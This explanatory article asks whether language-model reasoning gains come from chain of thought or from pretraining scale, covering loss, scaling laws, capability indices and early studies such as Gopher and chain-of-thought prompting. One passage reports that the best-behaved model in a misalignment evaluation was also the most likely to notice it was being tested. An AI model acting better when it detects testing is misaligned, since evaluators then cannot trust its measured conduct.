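# Do reasoning gains in language models come from chain-of-thought or from scaling without it?

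## How language models are trained, and what a chain of thought adds

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write by picking one piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. This stage is called pretraining, and later stages turn the model into an assistant. Since OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024, those later stages have often included reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. Reasoning training is mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

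A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Scores in mathematics, science and programming have risen steeply since o1, and the dispute is over how much of the rise comes from the chain of thought and how much from larger or better pretraining.

### Tokens, base models and loss

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. For gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, OpenAI used byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur together. The resulting vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. At every step, the network assigns each of them a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1.

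During pretraining, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question.

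The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text it has not seen. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Here it is with invented probabilities for two models, treating each word as one token and starting from "I":

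| Next token | Weaker model: probability | −ln | Better model: probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.84 | | 2.17 |

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 17 for the weaker model and 9 for the better one. A perplexity of 17 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely words. Because the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, it is also called log-perplexity.

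The same number also measures how well the model compresses text. An ideal code uses few bits for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and many for those to which it assigns low probability, so better predictions produce a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), uses this equivalence to describe modern AI as mostly a set of methods for harnessing what comes out of training a compressor on a very large corpus.

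Loss is useful in the dispute over reasoning because it isolates one possible cause of the gains, better prediction of text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. If the loss of a company's base models barely changes while its products get much better at mathematics, better text prediction is unlikely to explain the improvement.

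But that independence is also a weakness, because the loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). He adds that different tokenizers and training data give different scores, which makes it hard to compare one company's models with another's. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions. A model trained on a lot of text like the test text will score well without being better at much else. OpenAI's own series avoids part of the problem by keeping the test text fixed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI scored the 13 base models in the series on unseen text from its own codebase.

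Predicting text is also different from solving problems. A wrong digit in the middle of a proof barely raises a model's average loss, but on an exam it makes the model get the whole problem wrong. Even so, Raschka finds it striking how well loss tracks the performance people perceive.

### What "scaling" covers

A developer can scale up pretraining by giving the model more parameters, training it on more tokens, or both. Either change increases compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute.

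Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to it, with an exponent for compute of about 0.05:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before but lowers the loss by less, first by 0.33, then by 0.29, then by 0.26.

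Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in the DeepMind paper known as *Chinchilla*, separated parameters $N$ from training tokens $D$ and added a floor:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The constant $E$ stands for the part of text that no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words a writer picked. A tenfold increase in parameters divides the second term by about 2.2, and a tenfold increase in data divides the third by about 1.9, but neither changes $E$. Increasing only parameters or only data soon brings little further improvement, because the other term does not shrink.

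The loss curve doesn't show how fast a model's abilities grow, because a small drop in loss could come from slightly better guesses at adjectives or from learning long division. The curve also assumes that methods stay fixed, but they improve. Researchers express the improvement from a method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of yearly model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as 12.0 times more compute would have, and better model designs and training methods as much as 3.7 times more. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests because loss cannot be compared between models trained on different data. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations,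 a tiny fraction of what a leading company uses, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "scaling without chain of thought" as a matter of size alone, since pretraining can improve without more compute.

The loss of OpenAI's base models fell slowly from 2022 through 2025. Cotra and Denain calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Steadily growing compute with a fixed training recipe would not produce this change, so either compute started growing much faster, or the recipe improved, or both.

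### Three ways to answer one question

A bakery packs 24 rolls into each of 17 boxes, then sells 139 rolls. How many are left? A language model can respond to this school problem under three different conditions, illustrated here with made-up outputs.

| Condition | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 269 |
| Short steps | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 139 = 269. There are 269 rolls left. |
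| Long chain of thought | Total first: 17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408. Is the question about rolls sold or rolls left? Left. 408 − 139: take away 140 to get 268, then add 1, so 269. Check: 269 + 139 = 408. Good. *Then, as the reply:* 269 rolls are left. |

To answer immediately, the model must produce the first digit of "269" right after the question, without writing anything in between. Researchers usually force this, for instance by telling the model to output only a number. When the model writes out steps first, the network runs more times before it gives an answer, and it can use the intermediate results it has written.

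An ordinary chat model produces short steps, often without being asked. They read like a worked solution in a textbook, moving straight from one line to the next. If the first line contains a mistake, the model usually carries it through to the end.

A reasoning model typically writes a long chain of thought that includes false starts, checks and changes of method. On a hard competition problem, the chain can run to many thousands of tokens. Many products hide this text or show only a summary of it. Some, including gpt-oss, let the user choose how much effort the model puts in. Choosing a higher effort is one form of inference scaling, which means using more computation for each answer.

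A "non-reasoning model" is one that has had no reasoning training, but it can still write out a chain of thought. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, for example, will both write out steps on a mathematics problem. A reasoning model in thinking-off mode has no separate thinking stage, but its visible reply can also contain working. A chart that compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones therefore mostly compares long chains with short ones. Anyone who reads it as a comparison with and without chain of thought will credit pretraining with gains that may depend on the short chains.

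### The tests and the index

A handful of tests recur in the evidence:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems much like the one about the bakery, most of them needing between two and eight steps.
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in five grades of difficulty. Level 5 is the hardest.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a real contest for strong high-school students, with 15 questions in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing earns next to nothing. OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers in the same format from an olympiad training programme.
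- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists can answer and that clever outsiders mostly get wrong even with a web search. There are four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

Scores on all of these benchmarks depend on the test conditions. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the version with extended reasoning scored 88.4% on GPQA without tools. It also warned against comparing AIME scores that models got with tools to scores they got without them. A model that can run code has less need to do arithmetic in its chain of thought.

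A test also stops distinguishing between good models once they all score near the maximum, such as above 95% on GSM8K. Comparing models from 2023 with models from 2026 therefore requires a measure that stays useful as models improve. The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a statistical method that the group described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. When several models have taken the same two tests, their scores show which test is harder. Enough of these overlaps link all the tests together, so every model and every test can be placed on one scale.

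Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two tests of abstract puzzles and unusual machine-learning tasks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore get 72% on ARC-AGI and only 59% on WeirdML. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from test scores alone. It uses no information about a model's size, its release date or whether it has had reasoning training.

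The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, on its medium setting, at about 142, with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a value. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index inherits flaws from its benchmarks, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests and a specialist model may get a low value despite being excellent at its speciality.

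### Compared with what?

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has an ECI of 139.7 in Epoch AI's data. How much of that score we attribute to chain of thought depends on which model we compare R1 with.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained from the same base model as R1 and scores 133.1, which is 6.6 points lower. Pretraining cannot explain this gap, since the two models share it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models from July 2025 are a similar pair, with the Thinking version at 144.8 and the Instruct version at 139.0. But V3 and Qwen3 Instruct can also write out short steps, so these gaps reflect only what reasoning training and longer chains add beyond that. Measuring the total effect of written steps would require making R1 answer immediately, and the gap would probably be wider.

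Even the paired comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 kept the base model but changed the later training, and scored 137.1, still as a non-reasoning model. R1 leads that version by 2.6 points.

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large non-reasoning model of February 2025, scores 137.6. R1 leads it by about two points, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The comparison doesn't control for base model or company, but it suggests that OpenAI got most of the way to R1's level without reasoning training, however much pretraining that took.

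The question therefore needs a specific comparison. One is how much better the same base model scores with a long chain of thought than with short steps, and with short steps than with none. Another is how much more pretraining compute a model without the long chain would need to match the score of a model with it.

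## Three views of where the gains come from

All sides agree that R1 beats V3, and that reasoning models usually beat non-reasoning models with the same base. They disagree about what produced the improvement and what to expect next, which affects where companies should spend their money. If the gains come from longer answers, companies have to pay a lot each time someone uses a model, whereas if they come from pretraining, the money should go to a better base model.

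### Longer answers, with a cost at every use

For years, companies improved their models mainly by putting more compute into next-token prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that this growth in compute, which he called the most important trend in modern AI, had ended. He thinks that since late 2024 companies have instead scaled reasoning training and the long chains of thought it makes useful.

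These two need very different amounts of compute. Reasoning training began as a tiny addition to pretraining. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reasoning training takes 1, ten times more reasoning training raises the total from 101 to 110, and a hundred times more raises it only to 200. Ord argues that these training figures understate the compute a smarter model needs. He thinks the model mainly learns to make good use of a much longer chain of thought, which it has to generate again for every question. Large companies were already starting to spend more compute on serving customers than on training, so answers that take 10 or 100 times as much compute are a serious problem. Having more customers doesn't help, because a company can spread one training run over a billion questions but needs a new chain of thought for each one.

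Ord also calculated that the extra tokens accounted for between 63% and 92% of one reasoning model's improvement, depending on the test. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds about as many percentage points as going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second step uses ten times as many additional tokens.

The timing of recent progress gives this view some support. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But companies have put much of their effort into reasoning models since then, which may partly explain why non-reasoning models have improved more slowly. The dates also don't match exactly, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the acceleration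 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out.

Ord's premise about pretraining fits OpenAI's history up to the time he wrote. Mowshowitz concludes in Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. The exception in his account is GPT-4.5, a larger model. He thinks pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

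### Harnessing what pretraining produced

Pachocki attributes most of the gains to pretraining. He considers progress on training better compressors the key to understanding how AI advances, because reinforcement learning and other methods applied after pretraining mostly use intelligence the model already has.

According to Weights & Biases' summary, *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said that learning to predict text produces intelligence because a model that predicts unseen text well must have discovered structure in its data. For example, a model could memorise the product of every pair of three-digit numbers, but a general procedure for multiplication takes up far less room and also works for pairs that never appeared in training. The team connected this idea to Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs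 that reproduce the data.

The team also argued that a small improvement in loss can change a model's behaviour a lot. This can happen when the improvement is concentrated in a few important tokens. In an invented example, the average loss on a 1,000-token computer program falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If the improvement were spread evenly, each token would become about 7% more probable, a barely noticeable change. But many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are almost certain already. If the whole improvement fell on the 20 hardest tokens, each would become about 33 times as probable, and a correct next step with a probability of 2% would rise to 66%.

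Raschka says pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools and carries out its actions) lets the model apply it. He says pretraining never plateaued and was simply "boring", while reasoning training and harnesses got most of the attention. He would still like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

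This view fits particularly well with OpenAI's finding that its models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, which Kaplan accepts, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. If models were improving only by writing more, they shouldn't be able to complete more tasks without a chain of thought.

A second point from OpenAI is harder to interpret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki holds that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Someone who credits pretraining can take this to mean that extra thinking does not make up for a model that compresses text less well. A critic can reply that perplexity then does not measure whatever the chain of thought adds.

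### Did pretraining stall, or only its compute?

Those who credit pretraining also explain the disappointing years by saying that the training runs hadn't grown enough. Under the 2020 scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss about twice as much as a tenfold one. GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 probably used closer to ten times as much as GPT-4. The scaling law therefore predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

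A company can also stop scaling pretraining while it still works as well as ever, because additional compute would improve its models more if used for reasoning training. To outsiders, this looks much the same as pretraining becoming less effective.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) applies a version of this argument to OpenAI. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, until a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could scale up quickly. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That left time for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw presents this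 as the hypothesis to beat, not as definitely true. It would mean that part of the 2026 acceleration was catching up, which a company can do only once.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, and often much less, according to a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish that 机器之心 reports. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms, so larger training runs explain at most part of Anthropic's gains. This is a problem for the argument from compute, but not for the broader claim that pretraining matters, since better methods can improve pretraining too.

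### Two sources that compound

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he said a limit based on loss does not account for anything that reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the example of GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

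On this view, a company can improve its models through pretraining or reinforcement learning, and can partly substitute one for the other. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards smaller, cheaper base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where a cap on pretraining loss would not apply.

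Pachocki concedes part of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that he raises with his own proposal. One is that it leaves out advances outside pretraining. Another is that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, the constant $E$ in the Chinchilla formula. The two chief scientists seem to disagree more about how well loss measures overall ability than about whether reinforcement learning matters.

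Kaplan's argument doesn't require the two sources to multiply each other, and whether they do depends partly on the scale. Adding points to a model's ECI multiplies its odds of success on a benchmark. On ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, the 6.6 points that separate R1 from V3 would multiply the odds by $e^{0.21 \times 6.6}$, or about 4. If a better base model adds another 6.6 points, a model that started with an expected score of 6% would reach 20% with one of the improvements and 50% with both. The second improvement looks bigger than the first on the benchmark, even though both add the same number of points to the ECI.

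A stronger claim would be that the same reasoning training adds more index points to a better base model. There is a hint of a similar effect in Kaplan's article. Four Claude models went through post-training around the same time, and 机器之心 reports that their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the most capable, which may be because stronger base models learn more from later training. But these scores measure conduct, not problem-solving, and Kaplan treats them as preliminary because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

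### What to expect from the next models

If Ord is right, the next models will improve mainly by writing more, so the best scores will cost more per question. Models with thinking turned off will improve much less. Scaling up reasoning training will also take much more compute. In the example with 100 units of pretraining, the next tenfold increase in reasoning training raises the total from 200 units to 1,100. Progress should then slow unless companies find a new source of gains.

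Pachocki links the recent groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's test text, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news. He also thinks a great many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November 2026, so his prediction about capabilities below 0.70 may be tested soon. If a base model at 0.69 were barely better than today's models after the usual reasoning training, that would be evidence against it. Raschka has more modest expectations. He thinks the big companies will keep investing in pretraining, and that some gains will come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

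If Kaplan is right, ranking models by loss will keep producing mistakes such as placing GPT-4.5 above o3, which has a higher loss but is more capable. A company that froze its base model would still make progress, though probably more slowly than a rival that improved both stages.

Higher scores from a new model are compatible with all three views, because developers usually change the base model, the later training and the length of the answers at once. Cases where at least one of these stays the same provide more useful evidence.

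### The cruxes

1. Did gains from pretraining slow? OpenAI's loss fell slowly through 2025 and much faster in 2026, so the answer may depend on the period. Ord's forecast needs a lasting slowdown. If companies had merely stopped making their training runs bigger, the slowdown could end as soon as they started again.

2. How much does reasoning training add to a fixed base model? A small gain would support Pachocki. A large one would be compatible with both Ord and Kaplan, who disagree about how it comes about.

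3. Is the gain in the tokens or in the training? Researchers can compare a reasoning model with its predecessor at the same answer length. If most of the lead disappears, the tokens were responsible for it, and users will have to keep paying for them.

4. Is the ability new? Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of getting it right at least once. If reasoning training raises the success rate on a single attempt to 70%, the model has become far more useful, but it may only have become reliable at something it could already do. This would fit Raschka's idea that post-training gives access to knowledge. Problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets, would be better evidence of a new ability.

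5. How much of the industry's progress remains with pretraining held fixed? If almost none does, loss is a good guide to ability after all. If almost all of it does, better base models have contributed little. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, puts the share at about half for reasoning models with downloadable weights, but is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading closed models.

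## What early scaling studies found about reasoning

Researchers were debating scale and reasoning before reasoning models existed. Their studies from 2021 and 2022 are dated, since the best models in them solved fewer than two thirds of the GSM8K word problems, which current models nearly always get right. But none of those models had gone through reasoning training, so the results show what size and written steps contributed without it. The studies also predate the years when OpenAI's pretraining loss improved slowly, so they can't be used to judge whether pretraining stalled between 2023 and 2025.

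### Gopher

The best early evidence that scale does little for reasoning came from DeepMind in December 2021. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens from the same text collection and tested the models on 152 tasks.

*Scaling Language Models: Methods, Analysis & Insights from Training Gopher* compared Gopher on each task with the best of five smaller models, usually the one with 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher on 79 tasks and up to 25% higher on another 57. It scored the same or lower on the remaining 16.

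Some of the gains were large. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6% on a four-option multiple-choice reading test taken from high-school English exams, while Gopher scored 71.6%. Fact-checking also improved on the FEVER test, in which models judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. When the models had no evidence to consult, accuracy rose with size and reached 50% for Gopher. But above about a billion parameters, larger models were no better at distinguishing claims that Wikipedia contradicts from those it leaves open. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models checked facts better because of greater factual knowledge rather than a deeper understanding of misinformation.

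MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams in academic and professional subjects, shows the contrast between knowledge and calculation most clearly. These averages come from the paper's scores for individual exams, where guessing would get 25%:

| MMLU exams | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher, 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Three in history | 29.9% | 75.4% |
| Five in medicine | 30.5% | 63.3% |
| Five in mathematics and statistics | 29.9% | 33.9% |
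| All 57 | 29.5% | 60.0% |

In high-school mathematics Gopher scored 23.7%, slightly below guessing. In abstract algebra it scored 25%, three points less than the 7.1-billion model.

The study also used 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many research groups built. Gopher scored 94% on general knowledge, up from 53% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. On temporal sequences, a task that involves working out when somebody could have done something, the score fell from 25% to 19%. Rae and colleagues wrote that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

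The BIG-bench paper lists algebra, arithmetic, mathematics and probabilistic reasoning as four categories of task in which scale made little difference. These categories overlap, and in this selection they contain only three different tasks between them, so the evidence is weaker than four categories would suggest.

Results on logic were also mixed. On the MMLU exam about logical fallacies, the score rose from 24% to 72%. On a BIG-bench task that asks whether an argument is deductively valid, all six models scored between 50% and 52%, which is about chance. Wide reading is often enough to recognise a named fallacy, but checking an unfamiliar argument usually means working through it.

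DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), grouped common sense with logical reasoning as an area where scale did not help significantly. But the accompanying paper explains that the smaller models already did fairly well on common-sense tasks, which left less room for improvement.

### More text instead of more parameters

Gopher had about 40 times as many parameters as the next largest model in the study but trained on no more text. Its loss was higher than the trend among the smaller models predicted. Rae and colleagues suggested that either the trend bends at that size or Gopher was under-trained.

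In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that it was under-trained. They had fitted their loss formula to more than 400 training runs. With their constants, Gopher's predicted loss is

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(2.8 \times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99.$$

In the fitted formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.25. An infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would still have a loss of 1.94. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) disputes the confidence intervals for this fit, so the second decimals are not reliable. Still, the formula suggests that a study that varied only the number of parameters had little to gain from making its largest model bigger.

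Developers had trained large models on relatively few tokens partly because of the 2020 scaling-law paper. It recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and token count should grow by about the same factor, or roughly 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and loss is lowest when this schedule matches the run's length. The 2020 study had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which distorted its estimate of how much data a model needs.

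*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) tested its result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter compared with about one for Gopher. Twenty became a common rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately use well over 20 because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

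Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU and 10.7 on BIG-bench. It improved less in mathematics, averaging 39.0% on the five mathematics and statistics exams, about 5 points above Gopher, while its average in medicine was 8 points higher, at 71.3%. It scored 31.9% on high-school mathematics, compared with Gopher's 23.7%, and 32% on temporal sequences, compared with 19%. On the test of deductive validity, Chinchilla scored 52%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

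Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only eight of the 119 MMLU and BIG-bench tasks, but four of those were in mathematics or logic. Some of these drops may be noise, since the fall in college mathematics, from 37% to 32%, is a difference of five questions.

So the lack of data explains part of Gopher's weakness in mathematics, but probably not most of it. Even the improvement is hard to attribute entirely to data, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and modified the tokenizer in a way that they say particularly helps with mathematics and chemistry. Two training runs at this scale are too few to separate these effects.

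### No room for working

Both studies tested answers given without written reasoning. For MMLU, Rae and colleagues put five example questions before each test question, with answers but no working. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "(A)", "(B)" and so on as the next text, and took the most probable option as its answer, without having the model generate any text. For BIG-bench, they did the same with the full answer options.

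BIG-bench tested models without having them write out answers, because the quality of written answers also depends on how researchers sample the text, and the aim was to measure the model itself. The flat scaling curves therefore only describe what a model can do without writing. Rae and colleagues observed that scale did not seem to help on tasks that a model must split into steps and carry out in order.

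*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, May 2022) tested the Gopher family of models on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. Gopher averaged only 13.6 points above guessing, and performance on these tasks rose more slowly with model size than it did on other language tasks. The models handled simple entailments fairly well but struggled to chain several inferences together.

Creswell and colleagues then ran the 7-billion-parameter model in a loop. The model selects the relevant facts from the problem, such as "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". A second prompt contains only those facts, and the model writes the conclusion, "Emily is afraid of mice". The program adds this conclusion to the problem and repeats the process. Without further training, the loop almost tripled the small model's performance on a set of ten tasks, and the small model often beat Gopher, which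 is 40 times larger.

The result is partly due to the loop's designers, who fixed the number of steps in advance and chose tasks whose text contained all the necessary facts. Even so, it makes it hard to attribute Gopher's poor logic scores to a lack of parameters alone.

### Eight worked examples

Four months earlier, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google had found a simpler way to get a model to write steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they put eight solved word problems before each test question and left the model unchanged. The standard examples gave only a question and its answer, while the chain-of-thought examples also showed short steps before the answer, like those for the bakery problem. The model tended to continue in the same style, so it wrote out steps for the new question too.

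They tested models from five families. The three sizes of PaLM, a Google model, got these scores on GSM8K:

| PaLM model | Immediate answer | Written steps | Change in odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% | × 0.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | × 4.0 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | × 6.1 |

The largest model scored 56.9%, beating the previous record of 55%. A version of GPT-3 had set that record with special training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

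When models answered immediately, a nearly 70-fold increase in size added 13 points, and the larger model still failed more than four fifths of the problems. Those results alone would have led to much the same conclusion that Rae and colleagues reached. When models wrote out their steps, the same increase in size added almost 53 points.

The benefit of chain of thought depended on the problem. On word problems that take a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without it. On a set that needs several operations, chain of thought raised the model's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Wei and colleagues expect chain of thought to help most when a task needs several steps, the model is large and its immediate answers barely improve with scale. Many of the tasks on which Gopher's results were disappointing fit this description.

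The researchers also tested whether something other than the reasoning explained the gain, using LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA scored 6.5% when it answered immediately and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning steps first. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra tokens but no content, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the steps had to contain something useful and come before the answer, at least for a model not trained to use extra tokens in another way.

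### Scale and written steps together

Small models could imitate the format of the examples in their prompts but not the reasoning, and Wei and colleagues describe their chains of thought as fluent but illogical. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire. Both models wrote out their working, but PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8. The researchers examined 45 of PaLM 62B's errors and found that PaLM 540B fixed a substantial portion of them.

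The early reasoning gains cannot be divided neatly between scale and written steps. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter model's immediate answers, written steps alone lower accuracy by 0.8 points and scale alone raises it by 13. Together they raise it by 52, so about 40 points appear only when a model has both. Steps also multiply the odds of a correct answer by more in the larger models, so the effect doesn't come only from measuring in percentage points. Scale and written steps therefore already reinforced each other before reasoning training existed.

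Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that their threshold for a benefit from written steps, around 100 billion parameters, isn't a fixed limit. PaLM 62B tripled its score to 29.9% when it wrote steps, while LaMDA scored about half that with more than twice the parameters. Pretraining may explain part of the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues list LaMDA's training data as 168 billion tokens, barely more than one per parameter, so it was under-trained in the same way as Gopher. A model probably needs good pretraining to benefit from written steps, and its number of parameters is only a rough measure of that.

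Creswell and colleagues' loop also helped a model well below the threshold. The model made one small inference at a time, so it did not have to plan a whole solution. Some small models may therefore have been able to carry out individual steps but not combine them.

### What happened to the flat curves

Some reasoning scores rose without any written steps. In BIG-bench's sports understanding task, a model judges whether a sentence such as "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is plausible. This one isn't, because Moutinho plays soccer. Gopher scored 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Chinchilla reached 71% and PaLM 540B reached 80.5%, both by answering immediately. With written steps, PaLM reached 95.4%, above the 84% scored by an unaided sports enthusiast. On this task, better pretraining raised accuracy more than written steps did, although the prompts differed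 between studies.

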